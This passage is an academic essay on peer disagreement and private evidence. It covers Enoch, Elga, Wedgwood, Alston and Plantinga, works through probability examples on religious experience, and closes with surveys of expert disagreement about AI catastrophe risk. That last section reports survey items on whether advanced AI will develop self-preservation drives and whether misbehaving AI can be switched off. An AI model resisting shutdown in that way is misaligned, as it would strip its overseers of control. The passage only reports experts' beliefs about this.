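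Bogardus and Burton anticipate the reply that discernibility comes in degrees, and that Mary may favour her own view to the extent that she can tell her insight is genuine. They ask why you couldn't then say the same about the race, if it was moderately clear to you that Horse A had won. They suggest that insight breaks the symmetry only when a person has direct access to a truth and can tell for certain that she does, as in the $450 case. They add that such disagreements are fairly rare, and that they would have preferred Pittard to be right.

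Bogardus and Burton's own standard may be impossible to meet. Pittard thinks people can be wrong even about things they apprehend directly. He imagines a neuroscientist who makes someone see only blackness while convincing her that she is having colourful visual experiences. Bogardus and Burton doubt that anyone could be that badly mistaken, but they accept that both introspection and insight can go wrong in lesser ways. They also acknowledge the worry that if insight is a physical process in the brain, it can fail as any causal process can. It would then be hard to see how anyone could have the kind of certainty they ask for, even about the $450.

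Pittard (2023), in *Rational Insight and Partisan Justification*, replies that requiring certainty would lead to very different verdicts on nearly identical cases. Suppose Ana is certain that a short proof is valid, while Ruth finds it almost as clear and is 99.99 percent confident. Each then learns that a peer rejects the proof. If only certainty justifies partiality, Ana may ignore her peer, but Ruth may have to lower her confidence to 50 percent. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in clarity should have such a large effect.

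This is a good objection to certainty as a threshold, but it doesn't show that moderate insight justifies partiality. We could also avoid the sudden jump by denying that Ana's insight entitles her to ignore her peer. Christensen's appeal to personal information would still let her stay confident when a peer denies something obvious, and it has no sharp threshold. Mary would gain very little from it, since honest mistakes about religion are common.

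Pittard therefore needs a relevant difference between understanding something and seeing it. In the same paper he responds to a critic, Thurow, who suggests that perception can justify partiality without insight. Pittard answers that where perceptual beliefs do have partisan justification, insight plays a crucial part. If so, insight and eyesight aren't on a par, and the horse race is a poor guide to Mary's case.

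It might help him that the race is over, whereas Mary can return to her reasons as often as she likes. She can look for the exact point at which other people stop following her and ask whether it still seems right. This would help her catch slips and hasty impressions. It would help much less with a mistake that came from her upbringing or from years of habit, because the same influences would affect her each time she looked.

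## Self-trust and the first-person standpoint

Mary can recheck her reasons as often as she likes, but she always has to judge them with her own mind. Some philosophers think this reliance on oneself matters when people disagree. If they are right, Peter might be able to favour his own intuition about free will over David's without showing that it is any clearer or more reliable.

### Two thermometers

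Suppose two thermometers on the same wall read 18 and 22 degrees. If they are equally reliable, like Christensen's two watches, we have no reason to favour either reading.

I treat you as a thermometer when I use your beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks whether people should treat themselves the same way. If I do, it seems that I can't trust my convictions over yours unless I already have reason to think I'm more likely to be right. The peers Kelly describes have no such reason, since any track records they have suggest that they are about equally reliable. White uses some probability theory to suggest that our predicament as thermometers may not be as bad as it seems.

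People sometimes have to question their own reliability as they would an instrument's. The drugged doctor does this when she has her dose checked. In *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, Christensen (2016) mentions more everyday reasons to doubt one's own thinking, such as lack of sleep or oxygen.

Nobody can doubt all her judgements at once, because she needs some of them to decide how far to trust the rest. Relatedly, *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that views treating our reasoning like any other instrument can't coherently account for people who are rationally unsure what rationality requires.

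The philosopher Berislav Marušić objects to the comparison for another reason. In *Disagreement and alienation*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, another speaker compares people who disagree to two racing drivers with similar records, one of whom has trained, tuned his car and now expects to win. Marušić replies that he thinks of disagreement as something one person does with another. This describes conversation well, but after their many conversations, van Inwagen and Lewis each still had to decide how likely it was that he was the one in error.

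### Enoch on seeing that someone is wrong

Enoch (2010), in *Not Just a Truthometer*, argues that we cannot and should not treat ourselves as "truthometers", devices that track the truth with a certain probability. He thinks the equal weight view gets most of its appeal from this picture. Even if I decided to treat myself as one truthometer among many, I would have to rely on my own judgement to make that decision.

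In *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*, Lee explains Enoch's argument with an example about chocolate mousse. Lee thinks a café makes its mousse with Guanaja chocolate, and his friend Solomon thinks it uses Caraïbe. Their past conversations have led them to regard each other as peers about chocolate.

1. Lee has to rely on his own judgement in forming any belief, including beliefs about how reliable Solomon is.
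2. So a large part of his evidence about Solomon's reliability is how often Solomon has been right, as far as Lee can tell.
3. As far as Lee can tell, Solomon is wrong about the mousse.
4. So Lee has new evidence that Solomon is less reliable than he thought. Unless he has a special reason not to, such as being drunk, he should now trust Solomon less than himself.

Enoch thinks Lee may trust Solomon less on the ground that "Solomon believes it isn't Guanaja, and it *is*". This is a claim about the mousse. Enoch accepts that Lee could be wrong about it, but thinks he may rely on it because his evidence about the mousse supports it. If Lee's ground were "Solomon believes it isn't Guanaja, and I believe it is", Enoch accepts that it would count equally against both of them, so he isn't giving Lee's opinion extra weight merely for being Lee's. Someone who hadn't tasted the mousse and had only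 heard the two opinions would have no such evidence, and should trust both men equally.

This reasoning begs the question against Solomon. According to Lee, Enoch replies that we have to beg such questions to avoid radical scepticism.

How much Lee may lower his trust in Solomon depends on how confident he may remain about the mousse. Suppose that, given what Lee knows, each of them is as likely to be a perfect judge of whether a mousse is Guanaja as to be right only 80 percent of the time. Lee therefore expects each of them to be right 90 percent of the time. Assume also that their abilities and errors are independent, and that they now disagree.

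| How Lee treats his own answer | Solomon's estimated reliability | Lee's estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| As certainly right | 80% | 91% |
| As equally likely to be right or wrong | 86% | 86% |

In both rows Solomon's estimated reliability falls from 90 percent, so Enoch is right that the disagreement is evidence against Solomon. But Lee gains an advantage only in the first row, where he has ignored the possibility that Solomon's answer shows Lee's own answer to be wrong. That row assumes Lee may remain confident about the mousse, which is the question the argument was supposed to settle.

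Lee objects that the first-person standpoint includes reasons for doubt. He knows that he makes mistakes about chocolate, and he knows from experience that Solomon makes no more of them than he does. He also knows that Solomon thinks Lee is wrong. When people argue, they try to persuade each other about the mousse, not about who believes what, so they evidently understand that the other side thinks they are mistaken. Lee concludes that Enoch's principle could apply only to the very few people who don't realize that they are fallible, or who can't tell that their opponent thinks they are wrong.

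Enoch could give a more cautious reply, based on his view that the right response to a peer depends on whether one's background beliefs are justified, including beliefs about what would be true if the two peers disagreed. If Lee was justified in thinking beforehand that either of them would be equally likely to be wrong, then by his own beliefs he should become less confident. If he wasn't, he may have good reason to favour himself, but it will come from what he knows about Solomon and chocolate, not from having to use his own judgement. Enoch concludes that there is very little positive theory to give about peer disagreement in general.

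### Earning a better record by disagreeing

Elga's bootstrapping argument about horse races applies equally well to chocolate. If Lee may be 70 percent confident of being right each time he and Solomon disagree, and the cases are independent, then after ten disagreements he should be about 85 percent confident that he has been right more often than Solomon. He could reach this conclusion without asking a chef who was right, and Solomon could use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion.

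Elga compares this to testing your colour vision by looking at a series of walls. Each wall looks red, so you conclude that it is red and that your eyes were right again. However many walls you look at, you are only comparing your eyesight with itself. Elga adds that even if Lee has been right nearly every time, merely comparing his verdicts with Solomon's gives him no evidence of that.

Under this argument, people can still sometimes use their own judgement to assess others. Elga says he would conclude that a forecaster was crazy if she predicted that it would rain eggplants tomorrow. A teacher who marks a pupil's sums against her own working learns a lot about the pupil. These judgements are reasonable because Elga already has excellent reasons to think that eggplants don't fall from the sky, and the teacher has years of evidence that she can add. Lee has no comparable reason to trust his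 palate over Solomon's, and he can't create one by counting their disagreements.

Enoch could say that Lee should take his whole history with Solomon into account, not just the disagreements. That would be sensible, but it makes any one disagreement matter less. If even Lee thinks Solomon's record over two hundred mousses is as good as his own, one apparent mistake hardly changes it.

### Judging strangers by how often they agree

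We have no long track record for most people who disagree with us. Karl Schafer's *How Common is Peer Disagreement?* (2015) starts from a basic entitlement to trust our own faculties. Schafer argues that if we have no special information about other people, our main evidence of their reliability is how often they agree with us. Since nobody agrees with us about everything, we should normally regard others as somewhat less reliable than ourselves. Peers would then be much rarer than philosophers tend to assume.

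Schafer illustrates this with two lists of answers to the same hundred yes/no questions. You know that each answer on the first list is 95 percent likely to be right. You know nothing about the second list except that it gives the same answer to 95 of the questions. Schafer concludes that the second list is less reliable, because the matching answers suggest only that it is as good as the first, while the five that differ suggest that it is worse.

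If the two lists make their mistakes independently, though, this is the wrong conclusion. Two lists that were both 95 percent reliable would usually go wrong on different questions, so they would agree only about 90 or 91 times. If $r$ is the reliability of the second list, the expected share of agreements is

$$0.95r+0.05(1-r).$$

This equals 95 percent only if $r$ is 1. The best explanation of the five disagreements is therefore that the *first* list is wrong about all five and the second is perfect. Schafer's conclusion would be correct if, for example, somebody had copied the second list from the first and made five mistakes. Someone's agreement with us can be good evidence of their reliability, but what it shows depends on how often we are wrong and on where their opinions came from.

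Elga also thinks that people have few peers on controversial questions, but for the reason he gives in the case of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and much else. One could object that Ann should treat all the connected questions as one large issue and give Beth's view of it equal weight. Elga replies that once Ann has set aside so much of what she believes, there is no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. She may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but they also disagree about whether that makes someone a better judge of ethics.

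This is a good reason to deny that the equal weight view requires Ann to suspend judgement, but it doesn't give her a reason to think that Beth is the one who has gone wrong. Elga himself says that the view gives no determinate verdict on the larger dispute. Most disputes in which people appeal to private insight probably fall somewhere between this one and the restaurant bill. Van Inwagen disagreed with Lewis about several large questions in metaphysics but still had plenty of grounds for admiring him as a philosopher.

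### Wedgwood on trusting one's own intuitions

In *The moral evil demons*, Wedgwood (2010) gives a different argument for self-trust, based on the role of intuitions in reasoning. The demons are influences such as culture and upbringing, which can lead people into moral error without their noticing. Disagreement suggests that such influences have misled somebody, and Wedgwood asks whether both sides should therefore suspend judgement.

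Wedgwood thinks that what it is rational for a person to believe depends on what is going on in her own mind. If cruelty now strikes her as wrong, this intuition can lead her directly to believe that it is wrong. Another person's intuition can affect her only through her beliefs about it, such as the belief that he has it and that his intuitions are a good guide. Wedgwood infers that it is rational to have a "fundamental trust" in one's own intuitions, and that it is impossible to trust other people's in the same way. Disagreement may still make it rational for her to be less confident, but she doesn't always have to give up her belief.

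Wedgwood is surely right that a person's own intuition affects her beliefs more directly than a peer's does, but it doesn't follow that her own is better evidence. If I read my thermometer by looking at it and yours by phoning you, mine affects my beliefs more directly. But if I know that yours is just as accurate and the line is clear, I have no reason to give your reading less weight.

People lack this direct contact even with their own intuitions at other times. Elga gives the example of Bob, who expects that by midnight he will be drunkenly confident that he can drive perfectly. At midnight that confidence will guide him directly, while his sober doubts can influence him only if he remembers them. He should still heed the doubts. More generally, Elga thinks that if you now reject a theory you accepted years ago, you should weigh your earlier opinion by how likely you think it was to be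 right, and not favor your current opinion just because it is current.

Huemer, who defends the view that seemings justify beliefs, also argues in his blog post *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms* that one's own experience is the only basic source of evidence. On his view, the fact that something seems true to someone else is not, by itself, a reason to believe it. But he says we have plenty of evidence that other people are reliable about many things. When someone else seems to see a squirrel, for example, there is almost always a squirrel there. So another person's experience can be strong evidence even if it isn't basic evidence.

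The free will case is harder than the squirrel case, because nobody has checked how often David's intuitions about free will are correct. If Peter may trust his own intuitions without evidence but needs evidence before he trusts David's, Wedgwood's asymmetry could decide the matter. Peter would be entitled to rely on his own intuition and would have no reason to take David's seriously.

### Why self-trust extends to other people

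*Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* explains Richard Foley and Allan Gibbard's reason for resisting that conclusion. They agree that we have to trust our own faculties without prior evidence of their reliability, since otherwise we would have to concede to the sceptic. But other people's faculties are much like ours. We learned our most basic concepts and assumptions from other people as small children, and most of us grew up in broadly similar surroundings. So if Peter trusts his own mind without checking it first, consistency gives him reason to extend some trust to minds that work in much the same way.

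Foley's argument supports trusting others only as far as they resemble us. Disagreement is evidence that they don't, so Foley thinks it can keep us from extending our self-trust to them. This makes his position more favorable to steadfastness than it first appears. However, a single disagreement is weak evidence that two people's minds work differently if they agree about thousands of other things. And even if David's mind does work differently from Peter's when they think about free will, that doesn't show that Peter's works better.

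*Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* goes further than Foley, though only about morality. It argues that learning of someone else's moral intuition gives you as much initial justification for a belief as having the intuition yourself would. To defend this, it adapts Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity isn't what matters in survival, and concludes that whose intuition it is doesn't matter for moral knowledge either. If this is right, two people whose basic moral intuitions clash should suspend judgement unless one of them has some further reason to rely on.

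The paper also explains why a good record on other questions may not settle such a clash. In its example, two people agree about every moral question except whether consensual incest is wrong. Each might say that the other's excellent record doesn't count here, because this question has turned out to be unlike the rest. That may be true, but if a record of good moral judgement predicts the right answer to this question no better than a coin toss, each person should also become less sure of her own answer.

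Wedgwood's view faces a problem even if we reject the argument from Parfit. Peter may rely on his intuition before he has any evidence that it is accurate, because he has to start somewhere, but this permission isn't itself evidence of accuracy. When he learns that David, who is just as able and had the same permission, started somewhere else, he needs a reason to think that his own starting point was better, and having had to start from it doesn't give him one.

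### The value of thinking for oneself

Robert Pasnau accepts that, from a purely rational point of view, people may often have to give a peer's opinion equal weight. But he thinks self-trust is valuable in itself, and that this value also bears on what people should believe, all things considered. He argues that in at least some disagreements, self-trust permits people to give a peer's view significantly less weight than their own, though he doesn't claim that it requires this.

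Elga discusses a worry that shows why self-trust is attractive. If you have 99 peers, the equal weight view seems to imply that your own careful thinking should get only a hundredth of the weight, so you might as well form your opinions by taking a poll. Elga accepts most of this. If 99 people who were as good at arithmetic as you independently got a different answer to a sum, you should become extremely confident that they were right. He adds that on political questions people have far fewer peers, and that those peers tend to agree with them already.

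Pasnau can explain what would be wrong with living by polls, even accurate ones. A student who always copied the most popular answer would never learn to work anything out. But she could do a sum herself, for practice or out of pride, and still believe the answer 99 others had reached. The value of doing her own thinking gives her a reason to do it, and perhaps to keep defending an unpopular view in a seminar. It doesn't make her answer more likely to be correct, and it can't be a symmetry-breaker, because it gives her no reason to think the others are more likely to be mistaken, and their self-trust is just as valuable as hers.

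Peter can only decide whom to trust by using his own judgement, and he needn't prove that his intuitions are reliable before he uses them. If he met a stranger who talked obvious nonsense about free will, he could reasonably conclude that the stranger was a poor guide. But when he applies the same judgement to everything he knows about David, he concludes that David is as good at philosophy as he is. He would have to distrust that judgement to dismiss David's intuition.

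## Religious experience as private evidence

Peter's evidence about free will is that a claim strikes him as true. Many religious believers say their private evidence is more like seeing or hearing, because they have felt the presence of God.

### James on mystical authority

In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), William James calls incommunicability the keynote of all mysticism. He quotes the medieval Muslim thinker al-Ghazali, who compares people without mystical experience to a blind man who knows colours only by hearsay. James concludes that people who have fully developed mystical states are entitled to treat them as absolutely authoritative, but that nobody else has a duty to accept their revelations uncritically. He adds that outsiders should allow that mystics may have glimpsed something real.

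James gives two reasons for the first claim. One is that we can throw a mystic into a prison or a madhouse, but we can't change his mind. That is also true of many people with delusions, and being impossible to dissuade doesn't make anyone's belief reasonable. James's better reason is that mystics seem to perceive facts directly, as the rest of us do with our senses.

However, people don't treat even their eyesight as absolutely authoritative. The man who seems to see the dean should reconsider when his friend sees an empty quad. James also gives mystics a reason for caution. He found that textbook descriptions of paranoia include the same voices, missions and sense of enormous importance as mystical experience, and he thinks both come from the same region of the mind. He says whatever comes from there must be "sifted and tested", but he asks this only of people who aren't mystics. A mystic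 who knows about this similarity has just as much reason to test her experience.

James's second claim is correct, but an outsider who needn't accept a mystic's report uncritically may still have to count it as evidence. James allows that mystics establish a presumption in their favour by agreeing with one another, though he thinks it a weak one because they agree less than they seem to. For example, among Indian mystics, the Sankhya school is dualist and the Vedanta school is monist. He goes too far in saying that appeals to numbers have no logical force, since several independent witnesses are better than one. But as he points out, religious schools selected and preserved the mystics who fitted the classic type, so their agreement is not that of independent witnesses.

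The mystic still has somewhat better evidence than her listeners, as people with private evidence usually do. But the difference is one of degree, and much smaller than the one James draws between absolute authority for the mystic and none for her listeners.

### Alston's comparison with sense perception

The philosopher William Alston developed the comparison with perception in his book *Perceiving God* (1991). In *Precis of Perceiving God* (1994), he says that apparent awareness of God can justify beliefs about what God is doing, such as strengthening or guiding the believer. He counts both dramatic visions and the faint background sense of God's presence that some people have much of the time as apparent awareness.

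Alston calls an established way of forming and checking beliefs a doxastic practice. In *Religious Diversity and Perceptual Knowledge of God* (1988), he argues roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can show that sense perception is reliable without relying on it. It helps us predict events, but we have to look to find out whether our predictions came true.
2. Memory, introspection and reasoning have the same problem.
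3. We can't give up all these practices, and it would be arbitrary to keep only some of them. So it is rational to accept any socially established practice unless we have reason to think it unreliable.
4. The Christian practice of forming beliefs from apparent awareness of God is socially established, and we have no sufficient reason to think it unreliable.
5. So it is rational for Christians to take part in it and to regard it as reliable.

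Alston can still reject some claims about what God told people. Christians check such claims against the Bible and church tradition, and they look for signs of spiritual growth. A practice can lose its standing if its results constantly contradict one another or those of a better established practice. It can gain support by succeeding on its own terms, which reading tea leaves fails to do.

In *Does Religious Experience Justify Religious Belief?*, an exchange with Alston, Evan Fales argues that religious experiences justify beliefs only if people can cross-check them and show that they come from God. Alston generally answers such demands by saying that they impose the rules of one practice on another. Physical objects behave regularly, so we can say when a competent observer ought to see one, but God might not appear predictably.

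Alston is right that circularity alone doesn't make religious experience worse evidence than eyesight. But eyesight has passed harder tests. If engineers misread their instruments, their bridge may collapse, and everyone will know. A Christian who doesn't grow spiritually can blame her own lack of effort, so Christian religious practice runs less risk of failing by its own standards.

Step 3 also has a gap. Alston admits that his defence of it is partly practical, since it would be foolish to abandon established practices when we have no neutral way to sort the good from the bad. That gives us a reason to keep using them without showing that they usually lead to the truth. The gap seldom matters for sense perception, which has no serious rivals.

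### Sitting tight among rival religions

Alston calls the diversity of religions the most severe difficulty for his position. Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists have their own practices for forming and checking religious beliefs, and the resulting beliefs conflict. For the sake of argument, he assumes the worst case, in which a Christian has no neutral reason to think her practice is better than theirs.

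He admits that this would be damaging in other situations. If witnesses to a car accident contradict one another, each should lose confidence in her own account unless she has reason to think she had a better view. Similarly, someone who forecasts the weather from her aching joints needs a reason to prefer them to meteorology or groundhogs.

Alston answers that the witnesses and forecasters know what would settle their disputes. Further witnesses could come forward, and the forecasters could compare their records. Christians and Buddhists share no such procedure. Even if the Christian practice is perfectly reliable, nobody knows what a non-circular proof of its reliability would look like, so Alston thinks the lack of one shouldn't count heavily against the practice.

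He illustrates this with imaginary cultures that see the world differently. We see separate objects in space. People in a second culture see one continuous medium that is denser in some places than in others, and people in a third see a succession of momentary events. All three cultures get around equally well and have equally advanced physics. Alston thinks the only rational course for us would be to "sit tight" with our own way of seeing. He thinks members of other religions may likewise sit tight with their own beliefs.

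The example gives us more reason to carry on as before than to be confident that our beliefs are true. We could go on using our eyes to avoid walking into trees while doubting that the world consists of separate objects. The lack of a shared test also doesn't make one's own side more likely to be right. Suppose two cousins inherit maps that put the same buried treasure in different places on an island. They can check the maps by digging. If the island sinks, they lose that check, but neither cousin gains any new reason to trust her own map.

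If four religious practices have equally good credentials and at most one of them is mostly reliable, then each has at most a 25 percent chance of being the reliable one. This is a serious problem for Alston, who holds that a practice justifies beliefs only if it is reliable. He agrees that religious diversity should lower a Christian's confidence, though he doesn't see how to say by how much, and he maintains that it doesn't make her belief irrational.

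In *Reply to Commentators* (1994), Alston adds that philosophy is a rational practice even though its persistent disagreements show that it isn't very reliable. That seems right, but people can do philosophy without being confident of their conclusions. A Christian could likewise keep praying and going to church while unsure that Christianity is true. Alston later argued that faith requires only accepting a claim, in the sense of taking it for granted in one's thinking and acting, and that people can do this without believing it.

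He could also argue that more than one practice is reliable. Perhaps people in several religions experience the same reality, and none of the religions describes it quite correctly. But then a Christian's experience gives her better support for the beliefs those religions share than for the distinctively Christian ones.

### Plantinga and the faculty that works

Alvin Plantinga defends a firmer position, exclusivism, in *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000). An exclusivist keeps her own religious beliefs and considers incompatible ones false. In the section "Pluralism", Plantinga stipulates that she knows other faiths well and has no argument that she could expect to convince their followers. She therefore has nothing like Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete, which let him ignore colleagues who thought it was complete.

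Critics call this arrogant, and Plantinga replies in another section, *The Charge of Moral Arbitrariness*. Someone who suspends judgement also thinks that her attitude is better than the believer's, and she can't persuade the believer of that either. And if nobody should believe what others reject and can't be argued into, then nobody should believe that principle, because plenty of people reject it. This is a good answer to the charge of arrogance. But the symmetry argument concerns people whose grounds seem as good as one's own, and not everyone who happens to disagree. (It has a related problem, since able philosophers reject conciliationism too.)

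Plantinga's answer to the symmetry argument depends on his theory of knowledge, in which "warrant" is whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. As Swinburne (2001) describes the theory in *Plantinga on warrant*, a belief has warrant if it comes from faculties that are working properly in the kind of environment they were designed for, and if their design aims at truth and is likely to achieve it. Plantinga thinks that if God exists, people probably have a faculty for becoming aware of God, which he calls the *sensus divinitatis*.

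Suppose a Christian and a Buddhist are equally sincere and have equally vivid experiences. They might be alike in every way that either can detect, yet only the Christian's belief might come from a faculty that is working properly. In *Rationality and public evidence* (2001), Plantinga argues that any plausible objection to the rationality of Christian belief depends on whether Christianity is true.

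But a difference that neither person can detect doesn't entitle either of them to be confident. Suppose two walkers in fog have compasses that point in opposite directions. Iron in one walker's rucksack has disturbed her compass, but neither walker knows this. The other walker's compass works, and if she had been alone she might well have known which way was north. Now she knows that at least one of the compasses is wrong and has no reason to think that it isn't hers, so she should be no more than 50 percent confident in her own.

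Plantinga could reply that the Christian, unlike the walker, has a view about whose faculty is working. She believes that God has made himself known to her, and if Christianity is true, this belief may have warrant too. But if she thinks that having such a faculty requires Christianity to be true, her claim to have it is like a claim to genuine insight. She can't be more confident of it than she is of Christianity, so she can't use it to restore confidence she should lose on meeting the Buddhist. The Buddhist can also say that years of meditation have opened his mind to truths she can't see.

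Feldman objects that people with radically different beliefs have inner signs comparable to Plantinga's, and that Plantinga hasn't explained how someone who knows this can remain justified. Plantinga has a good reply to critics who say that Christians couldn't possibly know God exists without a public argument. He can say that perhaps they could, if there is a God who gave them a working faculty. But this reply shows only what would be possible if Christianity were true.

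### When experiences conflict

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Disagreement* applies the symmetry argument to a Muslim and a Buddhist. The Buddhist has had experiences that he thinks support the doctrine that there is no self. The Muslim can't share those experiences, but if she trusts his judgement, his report is evidence for her, just as her report of her own experiences is evidence for him.

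The article also describes a way she might justify giving her own experience more weight. People use the same superlatives for very different experiences, so his "utterly profound" may describe a weaker experience than hers does. If she can easily imagine an experience weaker than her own but not a stronger one, she might reasonably conclude that hers is better evidence. This isn't very convincing, because a man in the worst pain of his life may be unable to imagine anything worse, but he shouldn't conclude that nobody else in the hospital is suffering more. Intensity is also a doubtful sign of truth, as James's comparison with paranoia suggests.

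De Cruz, in *Religious Disagreement*, imagines a Shinto priestess, Nobuyo, who regularly feels the presence of *kami*, the spirits of her shrine. Nobuyo could appeal to Richard Swinburne's principle of credulity, the principle that if something seems to be present, it probably is. But a Christian who seems to meet the only God there is can appeal to it too. Like Feldman, De Cruz concludes that private evidence can't break the symmetry unless one person has a special reason to think she is less likely than the other to be wrong.

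People who have religious experiences are often unsure of them. De Cruz describes the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann's research among evangelical Christians, who gradually learn to tell God's voice from their own thoughts. They practise through prayer and exercises such as imagining an evening out with God. They feel certain that God exists but are often unsure whether a particular experience came from God. One of them admitted that the cause is sometimes "just our burrito from lunch". Their certainty evidently doesn't come from any one experience.

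*The Cognitive Penetrability of Religious Perception* examines the possibility that what people perceive also depends on their religious concepts. If Christians would seem to meet Christ and Nobuyo would seem to meet *kami* whichever religion was true, their experiences do little to show which religion is true. The experiences might still be evidence that something supernatural exists.

Suppose a woman starts with a credence of 25 percent in her own religion, 25 percent in a rival religion, and 50 percent in there being nothing supernatural. She thinks followers of either religion have a 30 percent chance of a striking experience if their own religion is true, 20 percent if the other one is, and 10 percent if there is nothing supernatural. She has such an experience, and then learns that a follower of the rival religion has had one too. If the two experiences are independent given which possibility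 is true, her credences should change as follows.

| | Her religion | The rival religion | Nothing supernatural |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| After her own experience | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| After hearing of the other experience | 43% | 43% | 14% |

On these figures, the rival experience doesn't lower her confidence in her own religion, but it removes her reason for preferring that religion to the other.

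Her conclusion should depend largely on how common such experiences would be in a world without gods or spirits. If practice and imagination would produce them 20 percent of the time, she should end up at 30 percent for each religion and 40 percent for nothing supernatural. Luhrmann's research somewhat supports a higher figure, because it shows how much training contributes to these experiences. But the research doesn't rule out that training helps people notice something real, as it does with wine tasters.

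De Cruz doesn't think that religious disagreement should turn everyone into agnostics. People's backgrounds affect how they evaluate evidence, and in her view this allows them to keep many of their religious beliefs while taking other people's seriously. This describes many thoughtful believers well, but it is less persuasive as a justification. As De Cruz recounts, al-Ghazali noticed in his youth that Christian children grew up to be Christians and Muslim children grew up to be Muslims. If Nobuyo knows that she would probably have judged the evidence differently had she grown up in Texas, she has a reason to be less sure of her judgement.

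### People who experience nothing

A non-believer may have no rival experience to report, only that he has never had a religious experience. The same is true of many believers. In a survey that De Cruz cites, about 90 percent of Americans said they believed in God, but only 59 percent had religious experiences regularly.

Experiencing nothing is evidence against God's existence only if it is less likely to happen when God exists than when he doesn't. Let $e$ be the probability that a particular person has an experience of God if God exists, and $f$ the probability that he seems to have one if God doesn't exist. If he has none, the likelihood ratio in favour of God's existence is

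$$\frac{1-e}{1-f}.$$

For someone who has never prayed, $e$ and $f$ may both be low. If $e$ is 10 percent and $f$ is 5 percent, the ratio is about 0.95, which would lower a credence of 50 percent only to about 49 percent. Both would be higher for a woman who has prayed daily for twenty years in the hope of a sign, because prayer makes an experience more likely whether or not God exists. If $e$ is 80 percent and $f$ is 50 percent, the ratio is 0.4, and her credence should fall from 50 percent to about 29 percent.

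Alston would resist assigning a high value to $e$. If a competent observer looks for a chair in good light and sees none, that counts strongly against someone who claims to see one, but Alston thinks we can't specify similar conditions for perceiving God. He also points out that a practice can be reliable even if few people take part in it, as theoretical science is. Both points help the believer when one particular person has experienced nothing, but they help less when a great many people have experienced nothing, because we may have expectations about a large group even if we can't predict what any one member will experience.

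The argument from divine hiddenness relies on such an expectation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it starts from the common theistic claim that God loves everyone and wants a relationship with each person. Such a God would presumably make his existence evident, yet many thoughtful people don't believe in him, including some who would like to. Their nonbelief is evidence against a God who wants everyone to know him, but hardly evidence against Nobuyo's *kami*, since nobody would expect people in Ohio to encounter it.

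Believers can sometimes explain why others experience nothing. A Christian might say that only the pure in heart perceive God, and a Buddhist that the truth becomes clear only after long meditation. If such an explanation is correct, $e$ is low for people who don't meet the condition, and their lack of experience is weak evidence against the belief. But it doesn't explain why people who seem to meet the condition experience nothing, such as someone who has loved others selflessly and prayed sincerely all her life.

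A believer who has had an experience and a non-believer who hasn't are in asymmetrical positions. If $e$ is 10 percent and $f$ is 5 percent for both, her experience has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of God's existence, while his lack of one has a ratio of 0.95 and barely counts against it. If both start at 50 percent and trust each other's reports, both should move to about 65 percent. So her private evidence is stronger than his, but it gives him a reason to move towards her view as well as giving her a reason to keep it. In practice he may have little reason to move, because he probably already knew that millions of people report such experiences and took this into account.

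Some atheists have private evidence that is more than a failure to experience God. De Cruz mentions that the suffering of innocent children may give an atheist an experience of God's non-existence. It might seem to a nurse at a dying child's bedside that nobody is watching over them, and her experience may be as vivid as a mystic's. But people can see that a room is empty only if they would have seen anyone who was in it, and believers will deny that God would have made himself felt at that bedside.

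## Private evidence in the dispute over AI catastrophe risk

AI researchers disagree widely about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, with AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The main arguments on both sides are public, so someone who has studied them and still firmly holds one of these extreme views may be relying partly on something she can't pass on.

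The studies below measure what people believe about AI and don't use the philosophers' notion of private evidence. Applying the philosophers' tests to this dispute is new. Hanna and Marcus, who claim private evidence in the examples, are invented.

### How far apart the two sides are

Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, the technology behind current AI. Their opinions fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a tool humans can control, and those in the other expect future systems to act more like agents with drives of their own. The table gives average agreement with three statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

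| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups differ far more about whether we could switch off a misbehaving AI than about whether it would want to preserve itself. But these averages are rough, because only one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

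The respondents also divide less clearly than the two clusters suggest. More than three quarters agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

People disagree much less about how powerful AI will become. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a survey from April and May 2026 to compare AI experts with superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records at predicting world events. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median member of each group saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens,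 the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The two groups also gave nearly the same chance, 35 and 34 percent, that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of electricity. The published highlights include no probability of catastrophe, so we can't tell from them whether the groups have moved closer on that question. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that in an earlier tournament run by the Institute, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent on average, while superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent.

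### Eight weeks of trying to find the cause

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed even more widely and asked them to work out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI risk or related subjects. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

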